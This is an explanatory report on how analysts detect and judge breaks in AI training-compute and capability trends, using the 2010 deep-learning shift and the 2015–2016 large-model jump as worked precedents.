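# Earlier breaks in AI compute and capability trends as precedents for the reasoning-model era

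## What a trend break is and how one is detected

A trend break is a date after which a different line fits the data better than the earlier line extended. Researchers look for breaks both in the amount of computation used to train AI systems, which is an input to progress, and in the systems' capabilities, an output measured by standard tests called benchmarks. Growth in training computation changed pace around 2010, and analysts have argued for further changes in 2015–2016, 2018 and 2020. Measured capability began to rise faster in 2024, around the time companies introduced "reasoning models".

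After the change in 2024, a forecaster in late 2026 has to choose which of two trends to extend. Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI systems, rates models on a single scale of capability. On data from September 2026, it found that the best reasoning models had gained 14 points a year, against 6 for the best models of the older kind. Over three years, the faster trend would add 42 points and the slower one 18. About 24 points separate OpenAI's GPT-4 (March 2023) and GPT-5 (August 2025), so the faster trend implies nearly two more advances of that size by late 2029, and the slower one three quarters of an advance. Earlier breaks are the obvious guide to this choice, but using them requires knowing how a break is detected.

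### Training compute and its estimation

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations in a model's final training run. The unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation such as an addition or a multiplication, so 1e25 FLOP is 10^25 operations. The definition excludes experiments and abandoned runs because developers generally do not report them, according to Epoch AI's *Compute trends across three eras of machine learning* (2022).

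Developers often don't publish the final figure either, so outsiders estimate it in one of two ways. The first is to count operations. For a language model, the usual rule is six operations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) per token (a word or fragment of a word) of training text. Two of the six are for running the model forwards, and four are for working out how to adjust it. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, has 37 billion parameters active at a time and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the estimate is 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3.3e24 FLOP.

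The second way is to multiply chip time by the chips' peak speed and by their utilisation, the share of peak speed they actually reach. DeepSeek reported about 2.7 million chip-hours for DeepSeek-V3's main training run, on chips with a peak speed of 1.5e15 operations per second. At full utilisation that would be 1.5e25 FLOP, more than four times the counted figure. The data notes in Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* work backwards from the count to a utilisation of about 22%. When a model's size is secret, nobody can do this check, and utilisation has to be guessed. Epoch AI's 2022 dataset often assumed 10%, which would have put DeepSeek-V3 at less than half of its counted total.

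Estimates of training compute are normally off by as much as a factor of two. Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4 is 2.1e25 FLOP, with a 90% interval from 8.2e24 to 4.4e25. Such errors matter little over a long record, since training compute grew about ten-billion-fold between 2010 and 2022, but they can matter a good deal over a short one. When compute grows fourfold a year, a factor of two is six months of growth. The estimates are worse for reasoning models, which go through a second stage of training whose size developers seldom disclose. For Kimi K2 Thinking, Epoch AI could only assume that this stage added between 1% and 100% to the compute of the earlier stages.

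### Log scales and doubling times

On an ordinary chart, a quantity that quadruples every year lies flat along the bottom for most of its history and then leaves through the top. Analysts plot its logarithm instead, so that equal multiplications become equal steps and steady exponential growth becomes a straight line:

log₁₀ C(t) = a + b·t

Here C is training compute, t is time in years, and the slope b is growth in orders of magnitude (factors of ten) per year, so compute multiplies by 10^b each year. Many authors instead quote a doubling time of d months, which equals growth by a factor of 2^(12/d) a year. The table converts three doubling times that recur in the literature.

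| Doubling time | Growth per year | Orders of magnitude per year | Growth over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.4 months | 11.5× | 1.06 | about 200,000× |
| 5.7 months | 4.3× | 0.63 | about 1,500× |
| 21.3 months | 1.5× | 0.17 | about 7× |

Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez of OpenAI published the 3.4-month figure in 2018, based on about 15 systems released since 2012. The other two figures come from *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (2022), in which Sevilla, Heim and colleagues fitted straight lines to the logarithm of compute for more than a hundred systems. They found a doubling time of 21.3 months for 1952 to 2010 and 5.7 months for most models after that. The last column of the table shows why a difference of a couple of months in doubling time matters. Rounding can also change a doubling time substantially when growth is slow. Sevilla and colleagues list the early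 slope as 0.2 orders of magnitude a year, which converts to 18 months, and their paper gives the doubling time as 21.3 months in its results, "roughly every 20 months" in its abstract and 18 months in its conclusion.

### Reasoning models, the ECI and the time horizon

A reasoning model is a language model trained, largely by reinforcement learning, to write out long chains of thought before answering. In reinforcement learning, the model makes many attempts and the training strengthens whatever led to success. The first reasoning model was OpenAI's o1-preview, in September 2024. The category is imprecise because the term covers several changes that arrived together. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) points out that within the same few months developers also put more reinforcement learning into training and used more computation when models were answering.

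The scale in the forecaster's problem is the Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI. A single benchmark is a poor instrument for long trends, since early models all score near zero on it and later ones all score near 100%. The ECI combines 41 benchmarks into one score for each model. Epoch AI assumes that a model's expected result on a benchmark follows an S-shaped curve,

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

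in which C is the model's capability, D the difficulty of the benchmark, and α how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. Epoch AI estimates all three quantities together from the overlap between models and benchmarks, and uses no information about release dates or training compute, so any regular rise over time comes from the results. The numbers themselves are arbitrary: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model of June 2024, sits at 130 by convention and GPT-5 at 150. A slope of 14 points a year means nothing alone, as Epoch AI's guide to the index warns, but a slope that doubles does mean faster progress.

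METR, which tests AI systems independently, uses a more tangible measure called the time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that a model completes with 50% probability. GPT-4's time horizon was about five minutes. Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, reached nearly five hours, with an uncertainty interval from under two hours to over twenty. Analysts take the logarithm of the time horizon, as they do with compute.

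The two measures agree fairly well. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the paper behind the ECI, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) fitted a straight line from capability score to the logarithm of the time horizon. They used about 60% of the models that had both measures and held back the rest for checking. The line accounted for 85% of the variation. This agreement is reassuring because a bend in a capability series is harder to interpret than a bend in compute. Compute is counted in operations, which are the same unit in any year, whereas the formula for a capability index determines what counts as an equal step. A different formula that stretched the upper end of the scale could turn a straight line into a bent one.

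### The shapes a break can take

Let y be the logarithm of compute or a capability score, and let τ be the date of the break. The term 1[t ≥ τ] is 0 before τ and 1 from τ onward.

| Shape | Formula | Parameters to estimate |
|---|---|---|
| One straight line | y = a + bt | 2 |
| Slope change | y = a + bt + c·max(0, t − τ) | 4 |
| Level shift, same slope | y = a + bt + J·1[t ≥ τ] | 4 |
| Level shift with slope change | y = a + bt + J·1[t ≥ τ] + c·max(0, t − τ) | 5 |
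| Quadratic | y = a + bt + ct² | 3 |
| Hyperbolic | y = a + b/(t₀ − t) | 3 |

In a slope change, the line bends at τ without jumping, and the growth rate goes from b to b + c. In a level shift, the line jumps by J at τ, whether or not the growth rate also changes. Suppose that compute grows fourfold a year. If it jumps tenfold and then resumes its old pace, forecasts from the old trend stay ten times too low. If the growth rate instead rises from fourfold to sixfold a year, those forecasts are only 1.5 times too low after one year, but the error compounds and passes tenfold before the end of the sixth year. A slope change is therefore harder to see at first than a jump, but it matters more in the long run.

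The quadratic and hyperbolic curves have no break date. Growth on a quadratic curve speeds up by the same amount every year, and a hyperbolic curve goes to infinity at the date t₀. Over a few years of noisy data, either can look much like a slope change, so a bent line can fit better than a straight one even if no break occurred. The forecasts differ, however, because a slope change implies a constant new rate, while a quadratic implies a rate that keeps rising. Epoch AI's first search for an acceleration in the ECI compared only a straight line and a bent one, leaving smooth exponential growth for later, and its 2026 study compared eight shapes.

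One of the eight divides the data by kind of model instead of by date. Epoch AI fitted one line to reasoning models and another to all other models, and the two lines overlap in time by some months. Sevilla and colleagues had earlier fitted a separate line to very large models. This design makes sense if a new kind of system has appeared alongside the old, but the result can depend heavily on how someone decides which models belong to which line.

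### Searching for the date

If the break date is known, fitting a bent line is ordinary regression. If it isn't, the usual method is to try each candidate date, fit the bent line that comes closest to the data, and add up the squared distances between the line and the points (the residual sum of squares, or RSS). The date with the smallest RSS is the estimated break date.

To look for a break in ECI scores, for example, Epoch AI started with 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025 and kept the 17 that set a new record. It tried 5,000 break dates, excluding the first and last tenth of the period, and required the two segments to meet at the break. The best fit put the break at 8 April 2024. In an earlier version, Epoch AI fitted the segments separately and then moved the second up or down until they met. Readers objected that this could miss the best fit, so Epoch AI fitted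 both segments at once, which changed the date by one day.

A bent line always fits at least as well as a straight one, because the straight line is the special case in which the bend is zero. A lower RSS on its own is therefore worthless as evidence. The Bayesian information criterion, BIC, is a common correction. For n data points and k estimated parameters,

BIC = n·ln(RSS/n) + k·ln n

and the shape with the lower value wins. The first term falls as the fit improves, and the second rises with every added parameter. Take a slope change that cuts the squared error by 30% and needs two more parameters than the straight line. With 40 models, the first term changes by 40 × ln 0.7 = −14.3 and the second by 2 × ln 40 = +7.4. The net change is −6.9, and the break wins comfortably. With 12 models the same improvement gives −4.3 and +5.0, a net change of +0.7, and the straight line wins. The balance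 tips at 16 models. Nothing about the size of the bend differs between the two cases, only the number of models on which it rests.

Real series of record-setting models are close to that margin. With 17 points, Epoch AI's bent line lowered BIC from 50.4 to 47.0, which by the formula means it removed about 40% of the squared error. Epoch AI converts the difference into a Bayes factor of 5.7, meaning the data are nearly six times as probable if the line bends as if it does not, which is decent but far from overwhelming evidence. When Epoch AI leaves out two outliers, a slope change in 2018 lowers BIC by 21 for the training compute of frontier models (those among the ten largest at release).

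### Why hindsight flatters a break

BIC counts the break date as one more parameter, like a slope, even though the search tried thousands of dates and kept the one that fit best. Points scattered at random around a straight line will nearly always include a stretch where a few low values precede a few high ones, and a search over dates will find it. Analysts also usually look for a break after recent results have surprised them, which adds a second, less visible round of selection.

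Ho and colleagues measured how often a search of this kind goes wrong. They simulated histories in which capability rose linearly, and in some of them the rate at least doubled after a set date. Each simulated model was scored on a random quarter of the available benchmarks. They then estimated capabilities from the scores, fitted a break date, and counted an acceleration if the ratio of the later slope to the earlier one was high enough. Under moderate noise, the method detected a real doubling of speed within two to three months. When there was no acceleration, it still detected one 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% of the time depending on the noise and the length of the record.

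Suppose one period in five contains an acceleration and the method never misses one. Out of a hundred periods, it will flag all 20 accelerations and about 30 of the 80 periods without one, so three alarms in five are false. Ho and colleagues' rule had no BIC penalty, and a stricter rule would raise fewer alarms, but later. They recommend the method only for flagging cases that deserve a closer look. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a web summary of the same work, adds that real accelerations may be more gradual than a single break date implies.

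A break date that comes from outside the data gives more protection against false positives. If someone had predicted in September 2024 that o1-preview would change the growth rate, researchers could test that claim on later models without searching for a break date. An analyst who picks the o1-preview release in 2026 has less protection, because they are choosing it in hindsight from the many events of 2024.

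### Bootstrapping and out-of-sample tests

Bootstrapping measures how much a result depends on the particular models in the dataset. The analyst draws a new dataset of the same size from the old one at random, allowing repeats, so that some models appear twice and others drop out. The analyst then repeats the whole search on a thousand or more such datasets. In 2,000 resamples of the ECI records, the bent line had a better BIC than the straight one about 80% of the time. The later slope was between 1.3 and 3.1 times the earlier one in the middle 90% of resamples, and the break date fell anywhere from March 2023 to August 2024, so the estimate of 8 April is much less precise than it looks.

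In other cases the bootstrap shows no identifiable break. In its 2024 review of training compute, Epoch AI looked for a slope change among notable models, which enter its database for citations, record results, historical importance or wide use. The best-fitting break date was December 2018, but the bootstrap interval ran from November 2013 to October 2023, nearly the whole record, and the interval for growth after the break ran from 3.9-fold to more than 100,000-fold a year. Presumably some resamples put the break so late that only a handful of models determined the growth rate after it. Epoch AI kept a single straight-line trend for the whole period.

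Another family of tests hides some of the data, fits each shape to the rest, and scores it on the hidden part. In ten-fold cross-validation, the analyst splits the AI models into ten random groups and hides each in turn. This can lead to a different choice than BIC. For the largest models from Google DeepMind, a fit with a jump and a slope change lowered BIC from 186 to 152, an apparently decisive improvement. But its average squared error on hidden models was 1.50, against 1.37 for the plain straight line, and Epoch AI chose the straight line.

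Hiding models at random is a weak test of forecasting, because most hidden models fall between visible ones in time, and filling a gap is easier than extending a line. In its 2026 study, Epoch AI therefore used an expanding window. It fitted each shape to the records up to a starting date (June 2024 for the ECI), measured the error on models from the following six months, then added one more record and repeated the process until the data ended. It also checked whether the ranking of shapes changed when single models or short blocks of time were removed, and counted any shape that came out ahead in at least 5% of those checks as a near-winner.

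This test comes closest to a forecaster's real position, but it still involves some hindsight. Epoch AI drew up its list of shapes in 2026, and a forecaster in June 2024 could not have thought of fitting a separate line to reasoning models because they did not yet exist.

### Why recent breaks are the hardest to confirm

All of these methods are weakest at the end of the record, where forecasters most need them. Some of the weakness comes from deliberate rules. Epoch AI's ECI search excluded dates in the last tenth of the period, and its compute review excluded any break that left fewer than ten models on one side. Without such rules, a search would very often find breaks in the last two or three points.

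The deeper reason is arithmetical. Suppose that r models a year appear at even intervals for T years after a break, scattered around their trend with standard deviation σ. The standard error of the new slope is then roughly

σ × √(12 / (r·T³))

The variance of an estimated growth rate falls with the cube of the observation period, because waiting longer brings more models and also spreads them over a longer baseline. Suppose ten models appear each year, each typically off the trend by a factor of two (σ = 0.3 orders of magnitude), and the yearly growth factor rises by 50%, from four to six, a difference of 0.18 orders of magnitude. After one year, the standard error of the new growth rate is 0.33, nearly twice that difference. After two years, it is 0.12. The difference reaches two standard errors, a conventional threshold, only after about two years and five months. This calculation assumes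 that the old growth rate is known exactly and that the analyst does not have to search for the date of the break.

The detection time of two to three months in Ho and colleagues' simulations does not contradict this. Their simulated histories contained dozens of models a year, mostly with little noise, and detection took about four times as long when the noise rose from half the baseline level to four times the baseline. The quick detections also came with false alarms.

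### What a settled trend is

A trend break can be real even if its new slope is not fit for forecasting, because a burst of fast growth can end within two years. A settled trend is one that was fitted after a break and keeps predicting later models within its stated error. A historical case must meet three requirements to count as a settled trend.

The slope has to stay constant after the break. One check is to run the same search on the later data alone and see whether it finds another bend. This requirement matters most for catch-up growth, the fast growth of a category that starts below the frontier, because that growth must slow once the category reaches the frontier. The check is weak on short records. By the formula above, neither half of a short series has a well-determined slope, so the two can easily appear to agree.

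The trend also has to predict models that were not used to fit it. Epoch AI, for example, made such a prediction for reasoning models by refitting their trend line to 500 versions of the ECI scores, to allow for uncertainty in the scores, and adding the scatter of models around each line. The resulting band should contain the next record-setting model nine times in ten. For early December 2026 the band runs from 165 to 175, with the line at 169. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported on 11 November that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 174, at the upper edge of the band for that week. One such result is weak evidence either way, because even a correct trend will miss one time in ten. Several models in a row on the same side of the line would be stronger evidence. The band is also about as wide as eight months of growth, so it can be used to distinguish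 growth of 14 points a year from 6 quite soon, but 14 from 16 only after three years or more.

Checking a fitted line against models already in the data is a much easier test than predicting new ones. Epoch AI started from GPT-3, at 3e23 FLOP in May 2020, and extended the trend at fourfold to fivefold growth a year. That gives 1e25 to 3e25 FLOP for March 2023, and GPT-4, which was released that month, is estimated at about 2e25. The match is good, but GPT-4 was among the models used to determine the growth rate. Epoch AI also reports that the data from before GPT-3 alone would have been consistent with anything from threefold to sevenfold growth a year.

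Finally, the trend has to hold under reasonable changes in which models the analyst counts. In its 2024 review, Epoch AI defined frontier models as the running top ten by training compute and found growth of 5.3-fold a year from 2010. Any cut-off from the top five to the top twenty gave between 5.2 and 5.4. Changing the definition made a larger difference. Epoch AI had previously identified large models by how far their training compute exceeded that of others released at around the same time, and that rule gives 3.7-fold a year on the same data. Over five years, the difference between the two rates compounds to a factor of six. Sevilla and colleagues, who used the older approach, acknowledged that they first chose the large models by intuition and then found a statistical threshold to justify the choice.

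## A lasting change of slope: deep learning from about 2010

Around 2010, the training compute of leading AI systems went from doubling roughly every two years to doubling roughly every six months, and it has not returned to the slower rate. The change coincided with the rise of deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers. No other break in compute is as large or has as much data on both sides, so this one is the most likely to have become a lasting trend.

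### The two slopes

Sevilla and colleagues collected 123 "milestone" systems published between 1952 and 2022. To qualify, a system had to learn from data, come with experimental results and advance the state of the art. It also had to meet at least one test of notability, such as more than 1,000 citations, historical importance or use in a prominent product. Systems from 2020 onward had not had time to gather citations, so the researchers chose those by judgement. They then dropped five systems that used very little compute for their time, many of them in new areas such as poker.

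The estimated doubling time for 1952 to 2010 is 21.3 months, based on 19 systems, with a 95% interval from 17.0 to 29.3. For 2010 to 2022 it is 5.7 months, with an interval from 4.3 to 9.0. The later estimate excludes the very large models that appeared from 2015, and including them gives 5.6 months. The intervals also allow for errors in the compute estimates, because each bootstrap resample multiplied every estimate by a random factor between one half and two. Even so, the longest doubling time in the later interval, 9.0 months, is just over half the shortest in the earlier one, 17.0 months.

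"Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning" reports no jump in level. Its trend line for the early period reaches 2e14 FLOP in 2010, and the line for the later period starts at 4e14 or 1e15, depending on whether it includes the very large models. That two- to fivefold gap is small beside the 150-fold spread among the five models from 2010 in Epoch AI's current list, which run from 3.5e14 to 5.4e16 FLOP. The change of slope had a much larger effect. Over the next twelve years the new line rose 60-million-fold, while the old pace would have multiplied compute by about 110.

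Girish Sastry and three colleagues at OpenAI had already found a similar early slope in 2019, in an addendum to OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018). They added about ten older systems, starting with the perceptron, a simple neural network from 1959, and found that compute had doubled about every two years until 2012. This support is only partly independent, because both datasets rely on the same few famous early systems and Sevilla and colleagues used OpenAI's estimation methods. The addendum's figures for old systems are also meant to be accurate only to an order of magnitude.

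Sastry and colleagues noticed that AI's booms and "winters" barely show in the early compute data. Histories of AI usually describe these winters as periods when funding dried up. The pattern may be faint partly because the data cover only systems that learn and exclude expert systems, programs built from hand-written rules, which attracted much of the investment.

### 2010 or 2012

Many accounts date deep learning from September 2012, when AlexNet, a neural network from the University of Toronto, won the ImageNet image-recognition contest. OpenAI also starts its modern era then. Sevilla and colleagues prefer 2010, which they justify by the history of the field rather than by searching for the best-fitting date.

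They argue that AlexNet's main features all existed earlier. AlexNet ran on graphics chips (GPUs), which were designed for drawing images and perform many simple operations at once. Researchers had proposed GPUs for machine learning by 2005 and had trained image-recognition networks on them by 2006. In 2009 another group used them for a network with 100 million parameters. In 2010 Dan Cireşan and colleagues built networks with up to nine hidden layers (AlexNet had eight by the same count) and greatly improved the best results on handwritten digits. Speech recognition researchers were also turning to deep learning. They held a workshop on it in 2009, and by early 2012 the field's leading groups broadly expected major advances from it.

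OpenAI writes that GPUs were uncommon in machine learning before 2012, whereas Sevilla and colleagues write that using them for large models was common by 2010. They list only a handful of projects, which shows that the method worked but not that it was common. OpenAI's description is probably closer for the field as a whole, but a few early adopters can change the slope of a trend line when the dataset has only seven systems from 2010 and 2011.

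AlexNet also doesn't stand out in the compute data, and it did not start the rise in compute. Epoch AI puts it at 4.7e17 FLOP, below the 6.0e17 FLOP of a system published two months earlier that learned visual features from unlabelled images.

For the slopes, the choice of date hardly matters, as the fits by Sevilla and colleagues show:

| Start of the new era | Doubling time before | Doubling time after |
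|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 21.3 months (19 systems) | 5.6 months (98 systems) |
| 2012 | 19.6 months (26 systems) | 5.7 months (91 systems) |

The rows differ only in where the seven systems from 2010 and 2011 are placed. Their placement makes little difference to the estimated growth rate, which also means that the compute data alone are not enough to date the break to within two years.

### How compute outgrew hardware

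The old doubling time is close to that of Moore's law, under which the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues, 2020) explains why. In the decades before 2009, hardware performance improved about 50,000-fold by one measure, and the compute used by neural networks rose in proportion. Computing power per dollar grew at about the same rate as computing power per chip, so the cost of training a leading system stayed roughly stable. If researchers spent about the same amount each time, compute could grow only as fast as the hardware improved. That would also explain why the AI winters barely show in the compute trend.

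Moving neural networks to GPUs then made them 5 to 15 times faster at first, and more than 35 times faster by 2012, according to Thompson and colleagues. But a one-off gain raises the level of a trend without keeping its slope steep, and a factor of 35 equals only about two and a half years of growth at the post-2010 rate. The gain presumably left no visible jump because research groups switched at different times and the software improved in stages.

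Compute kept growing because developers used more chips and ran them for longer. AlexNet's developers used two GPUs for five to six days. In 2019, Google researchers trained an image classifier called Noisy Student on about 1,000 of the company's own AI chips for six days. Technical limits as well as money constrained this growth. According to OpenAI, few groups before 2014 had the infrastructure to train on many GPUs at once, and between 2014 and 2016 adding more chips to a run brought diminishing returns. Larger batches of data, faster connections between chips and other techniques then raised the number of chips that a run could use effectively.

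The number of chips kept rising. Rahman, in *AI training cluster sizes increased by more than 20x since 2016*, compares a Google system that used 800 GPUs in 2016 with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which used 16,384 in 2024. Llama was trained with about 80 million times as much compute as AlexNet, on about 8,000 times as many chips. Faster chips and longer runs account for the remaining factor of about 10,000. On a log scale, the number of chips accounts for about half of the growth.

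Epoch AI has decomposed the growth in training compute for frontier models since 2018. Training compute is the product of the number of chips, the length of the run and the speed each chip achieves, so the growth rates of these three factors multiply and their logarithms add.

| Source of growth | Growth per year | 80% interval | Share of log growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| More chips | 1.69× | 1.50–1.91 | 40% |
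| Longer runs | 1.53× | 1.37–1.71 | 33% |
| Faster chips | 1.41× | 1.36–1.48 | 27% |

The three rates multiply to 3.6-fold growth a year, somewhat below the 4.2-fold annual growth in training compute, because Epoch AI doesn't have all three figures for every model. For the models where it does, compute grew 4.3-fold a year. The decomposition treats utilisation as constant, but Epoch AI's utilisation figures, which cover only 22 models, suggest a rise of about 10% a year.

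Growth of 1.41-fold a year is a doubling every two years, about the pace of training compute before 2010. The old trend has therefore continued as the contribution of faster chips, and developers have added to it by using more chips and training for longer, both by growing amounts.

Cost data support the same conclusion. Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* covers 124 systems from 2009 to 2022 and estimates that the cost of a final training run grew by 0.49 orders of magnitude a year (90% interval 0.37 to 0.56), or about threefold. Compute grew by about 0.65 orders of magnitude a year over nearly the same period. The difference of 0.16 comes from cheaper computation and means that compute per dollar doubled about every 23 months. Given the uncertainty in the cost estimate, the close match with the old doubling time is partly luck, but spending clearly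 accounts for most of the growth.

Dean (2019), in *The Deep Learning Revolution and Its Implications for Computer Architecture*, notes that computers became powerful enough to train large neural networks on realistic problems only in the late 2000s, just as improvement in general-purpose processors slowed sharply. A forecaster in 2010 who looked only at those processors might well have expected growth in training compute to slow too.

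### Whether the new slope settled

The new slope held steady within the original dataset. Sevilla and colleagues found a doubling time of 5.3 months for the 20 systems from 2010 to 2016 and 5.9 months for 60 later ones, again without the very large models. The interval for the first group ran from 3.9 to 8.5 months, so the data up to 2016 were already enough to rule out the old rate, but not to estimate the new one precisely. Growth was also fast within separate fields, with doubling times of 6.0 months in vision and 4.8 months in language. Game-playing systems were too few and too varied to show a consistent trend.

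In 2024, Epoch AI repeated the analysis with three times as many compute estimates, which made it a better test. The compute used to train notable models grew 4.1-fold a year from 2010 to May 2024 (90% interval 3.7 to 4.6). It doubled about every 5.9 months, close to the 2022 result.

Epoch AI's decision to keep a single exponential for these models came from comparing it with three other curves, none of which was reliably better:

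| Shape | BIC | Average squared error on hidden models | Resamples in which it beat the single exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single exponential | 1351.9 | 3.27 | – |
| Slope change | 1358.1 | 3.27 | 42% |
| Jump with slope change | 1361.3 | 3.28 | 46% |
| Hyperbolic | 1354.5 | 3.24 | 24% |

The single exponential has the lowest BIC, but its lead over the hyperbolic curve is small, with odds of about four to one. The hyperbolic curve did very slightly better on hidden models, and both kinds of broken line won in over 40% of the resamples. Epoch AI accordingly says it cannot rule out an acceleration. The table supports the single exponential only as a reasonable summary.

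The average squared error on hidden models is 3.27, which means that a typical notable model misses the line by about 1.8 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 60. Notable models include both the largest systems of their day and influential academic work done on a few chips, so the trend is a poor predictor of any single model's compute. Estimating the trend also requires data from a long period. For models released after February 2022, when the first study came out, Epoch AI found growth of 4.4-fold a year. That estimate is close to the earlier trend, but its 90% interval runs from 1.5 to 11.8, and 1.5-fold is the growth rate from before 2010. Two years of new data could therefore barely exclude a return to the old pace, and the evidence that the trend lasted comes mostly from the whole period since 2010.

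The estimated growth rate has also risen. Using only models released before July 2020, Epoch AI estimated 3.2-fold growth a year, with an interval from 2.7 to 3.8. Its later fit, on 428 models released up to September 2025, gives 4.7-fold in the regression table, with an interval from 4.3 to 5.2, but 4.4-fold in the accompanying text. The two intervals don't overlap. Over five years, growth at 4.7-fold a year produces about seven times as large an increase as growth at 3.2-fold.

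Some of this increase may come from changes in which models enter the list. Epoch AI's models from 2018 span seven orders of magnitude and include several small language models from universities, the smallest at about 1e15 FLOP. No model released from June 2024 onward is below 7e21 FLOP. Small models may have stopped being notable, but those from 2024 and 2025 have also had little time to collect citations, while a large commercial model qualifies immediately through wide use. The criteria listed in Our World in Data's *Notable AI models* in 2026 also admit any model that cost more than a million dollars to train, which favours recent, large models. If small models from these years are added later, the slope will fall.

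### Thin early data and the possibility of a smooth curve

The evidence from before 2010 is much thinner. It consists of 19 systems over 58 years, about one every three years, and these are systems that later researchers remembered and could still reconstruct. Sevilla and colleagues note that obscure, small experiments are easier to find from recent years than from decades ago, and that their collection favours academic papers in English.

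These weaknesses are unlikely to have created the break. Compute rose by nearly ten orders of magnitude between 1952 and 2010. Even if the estimates at the start and end of that period were wrong by as much as an order of magnitude in opposite directions, the doubling time would be between 18 and 27 months, still at least three times as long as in the period that followed.

The early data are too sparse, however, to show whether growth changed at one point or sped up gradually. Epoch AI says the contrast between the periods before and after 2010 suggests that growth may have accelerated smoothly. If so, there was no break, and the two straight lines fitted to the data approximate a single curve.

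If growth had been accelerating smoothly, it should have kept accelerating after 2010. The upward drift in the estimates fits that idea, unless it is a product of selection. The similar slopes before and after 2016 count against it, as does the fit to frontier models, where the hyperbolic curve has a BIC 37 points higher (worse) than the single exponential. Developers also went from spending roughly constant amounts on training to spending more each year, which favours a real change in slope. That shift may have been gradual, and a transition spread over several years around 2010 would fit the data about as well as a sharp bend.

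A trend that depends on rising budgets and longer runs can also slow down. Epoch AI estimates that runs longer than about nine months are not worthwhile, because developers would do better to wait and start later, and that frontier language models will reach that length around 2027. If run length stopped growing and the other sources of growth stayed the same, the 4.2-fold annual growth of frontier models since 2018 would fall to about 2.7-fold, unless developers made up the difference with more chips. Epoch AI has also noted that training compute grew more slowly around the release of GPT-5 in 2025, but it expects this slowdown to be temporary. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* still put growth for frontier language models at fivefold a year since 2020.

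## A jump in level: very large models from 2015–2016

In October 2015 AlphaGo, a program from Google's subsidiary DeepMind, beat a professional player at the board game Go. Sevilla and colleagues argued in 2022 that AlphaGo also marked a second break in training compute. They said large companies had begun to train a separate class of very large models, using 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as the rest, while ordinary models continued on their trend since 2010. That would be a level shift, though only for part of the field. In 2024 Epoch AI, co-founded by several of the same researchers, selected models by a different rule and found a slowdown around 2018 instead.

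### Two lines after 2015

For 16 large models from September 2015 to early 2022, Sevilla and colleagues estimated that training compute doubled every 9.9 months (95% interval 7.7 to 17.1), or grew 2.3-fold a year. Compute for ordinary models doubled about every six months, much as it had before 2016. The large models started far ahead, but the gap narrowed. In fits that start in 2016, compute rises from 4e21 to 6e23 FLOP for large models and from 3e18 to 2e22 FLOP for ordinary ones, so the gap shrinks from about 1,300-fold to 30-fold. That may be why the gap is given as 10- to 100-fold in the paper's abstract but 100- to 1,000-fold in its conclusion.

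The two trends cannot both last, because at those rates the lines would cross in about 2027 and the "large" models would then be the smaller ones. Sevilla and colleagues thought the slower growth might be noise, since their data included so few large models. They also suggested possible causes. A worldwide chip shortage began in 2020, and in 2021 GPUs in Germany and Austria sold for up to three times their list price. Splitting a huge model across many chips was difficult and required specialised engineers. Budgets may have reached a limit, and companies may have kept some of their largest models secret.

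Compute for the large models also grew unevenly. It doubled every 3.0 months up to December 2017 (interval 2.1 to 3.5, from seven systems) and every 8.7 months after that (5.4 to 14.6, from 15 systems). These intervals don't overlap, so even if the large models were a separate class, a single straight line fits them badly.

### The rule for choosing large models

To match the large models they had picked by eye, Sevilla and colleagues used a Z-score:

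Z = (log C − m) / s

Here C is a system's training compute, and m and s are the mean and standard deviation of log C among systems published within two years of it. A system counted as large if its Z-score was above 0.76.

That threshold is low. If the logarithms of compute followed a single bell curve, with no separate class, about 22% of models would exceed it. In the data for 2016 to 2022, 20 of 83 models (24%) do. If there were a separate class, there should also be few or no models just below its smallest members. But 12 models have Z-scores between 0.54 and 0.76, where a single bell curve would put about six. The comparison is rough, because each score depends on a different set of neighbours, but it gives no sign of two distinct populations.

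Sevilla and colleagues tested their rule by lowering the threshold to 0.54. This raised the number of large models from 20 to 32 but the doubling time only from 10.3 to 11.6 months. They found the small difference reassuring. It shows that the slope is not very sensitive to the threshold, but that could also be true if the large models were just the upper part of a single cloud of points.

They named 13 systems that could reasonably be classified either way, compared with 16 in their main estimate. The 13 included OpenAI's image generator DALL-E and OpenAI Five, which played the video game Dota 2. They wrote in their paper that they were "not confident in the distinction", and in a summary for Epoch AI's website Sevilla and colleagues called the three eras one of their "more speculative contributions".

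### Records before and after AlphaGo

Record-setting models, those with more training compute than any before them, offer a check that doesn't depend on the Z-score. Sevilla and colleagues found that the record doubled every 7.2 months from 2009 to 2016 and every 8.5 months from 2016 to 2022, with a jump around September 2015. The second doubling time falls to 7.5 months if AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, two stronger versions of AlphaGo from 2017, are excluded. The fitted line jumps from 3e18 FLOP at the end of the first period to 4e21 at the start of the second, or to 1e21 without those two systems.

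This is the best evidence for a level shift, because the level rises several hundredfold while the growth rate hardly changes. But it rests on seven records before the jump and seven to nine after it, and Sevilla and colleagues warn that outliers tend to dominate such a series.

Much of the jump has also disappeared from the data. Epoch AI's current list of notable models gives these records since 2010:

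| End of year | Record holder | Training compute (FLOP) | Multiple of previous year's record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | DistBelief NNLM (Google, language) | 2.6e18 | 4.3 |
| 2014 | SNM-skip (Google, language) | 3.0e20 | 115 |
| 2015 | AlphaGo Fan (DeepMind, Go) | 3.8e20 | 1.3 |
| 2016 | GNMT (Google, translation) | 6.6e21 | 17 |
| 2017 | GNMT | 6.6e21 | 1 |
| 2018 | ResNeXt-101 (Facebook, vision) | 8.7e21 | 1.3 |
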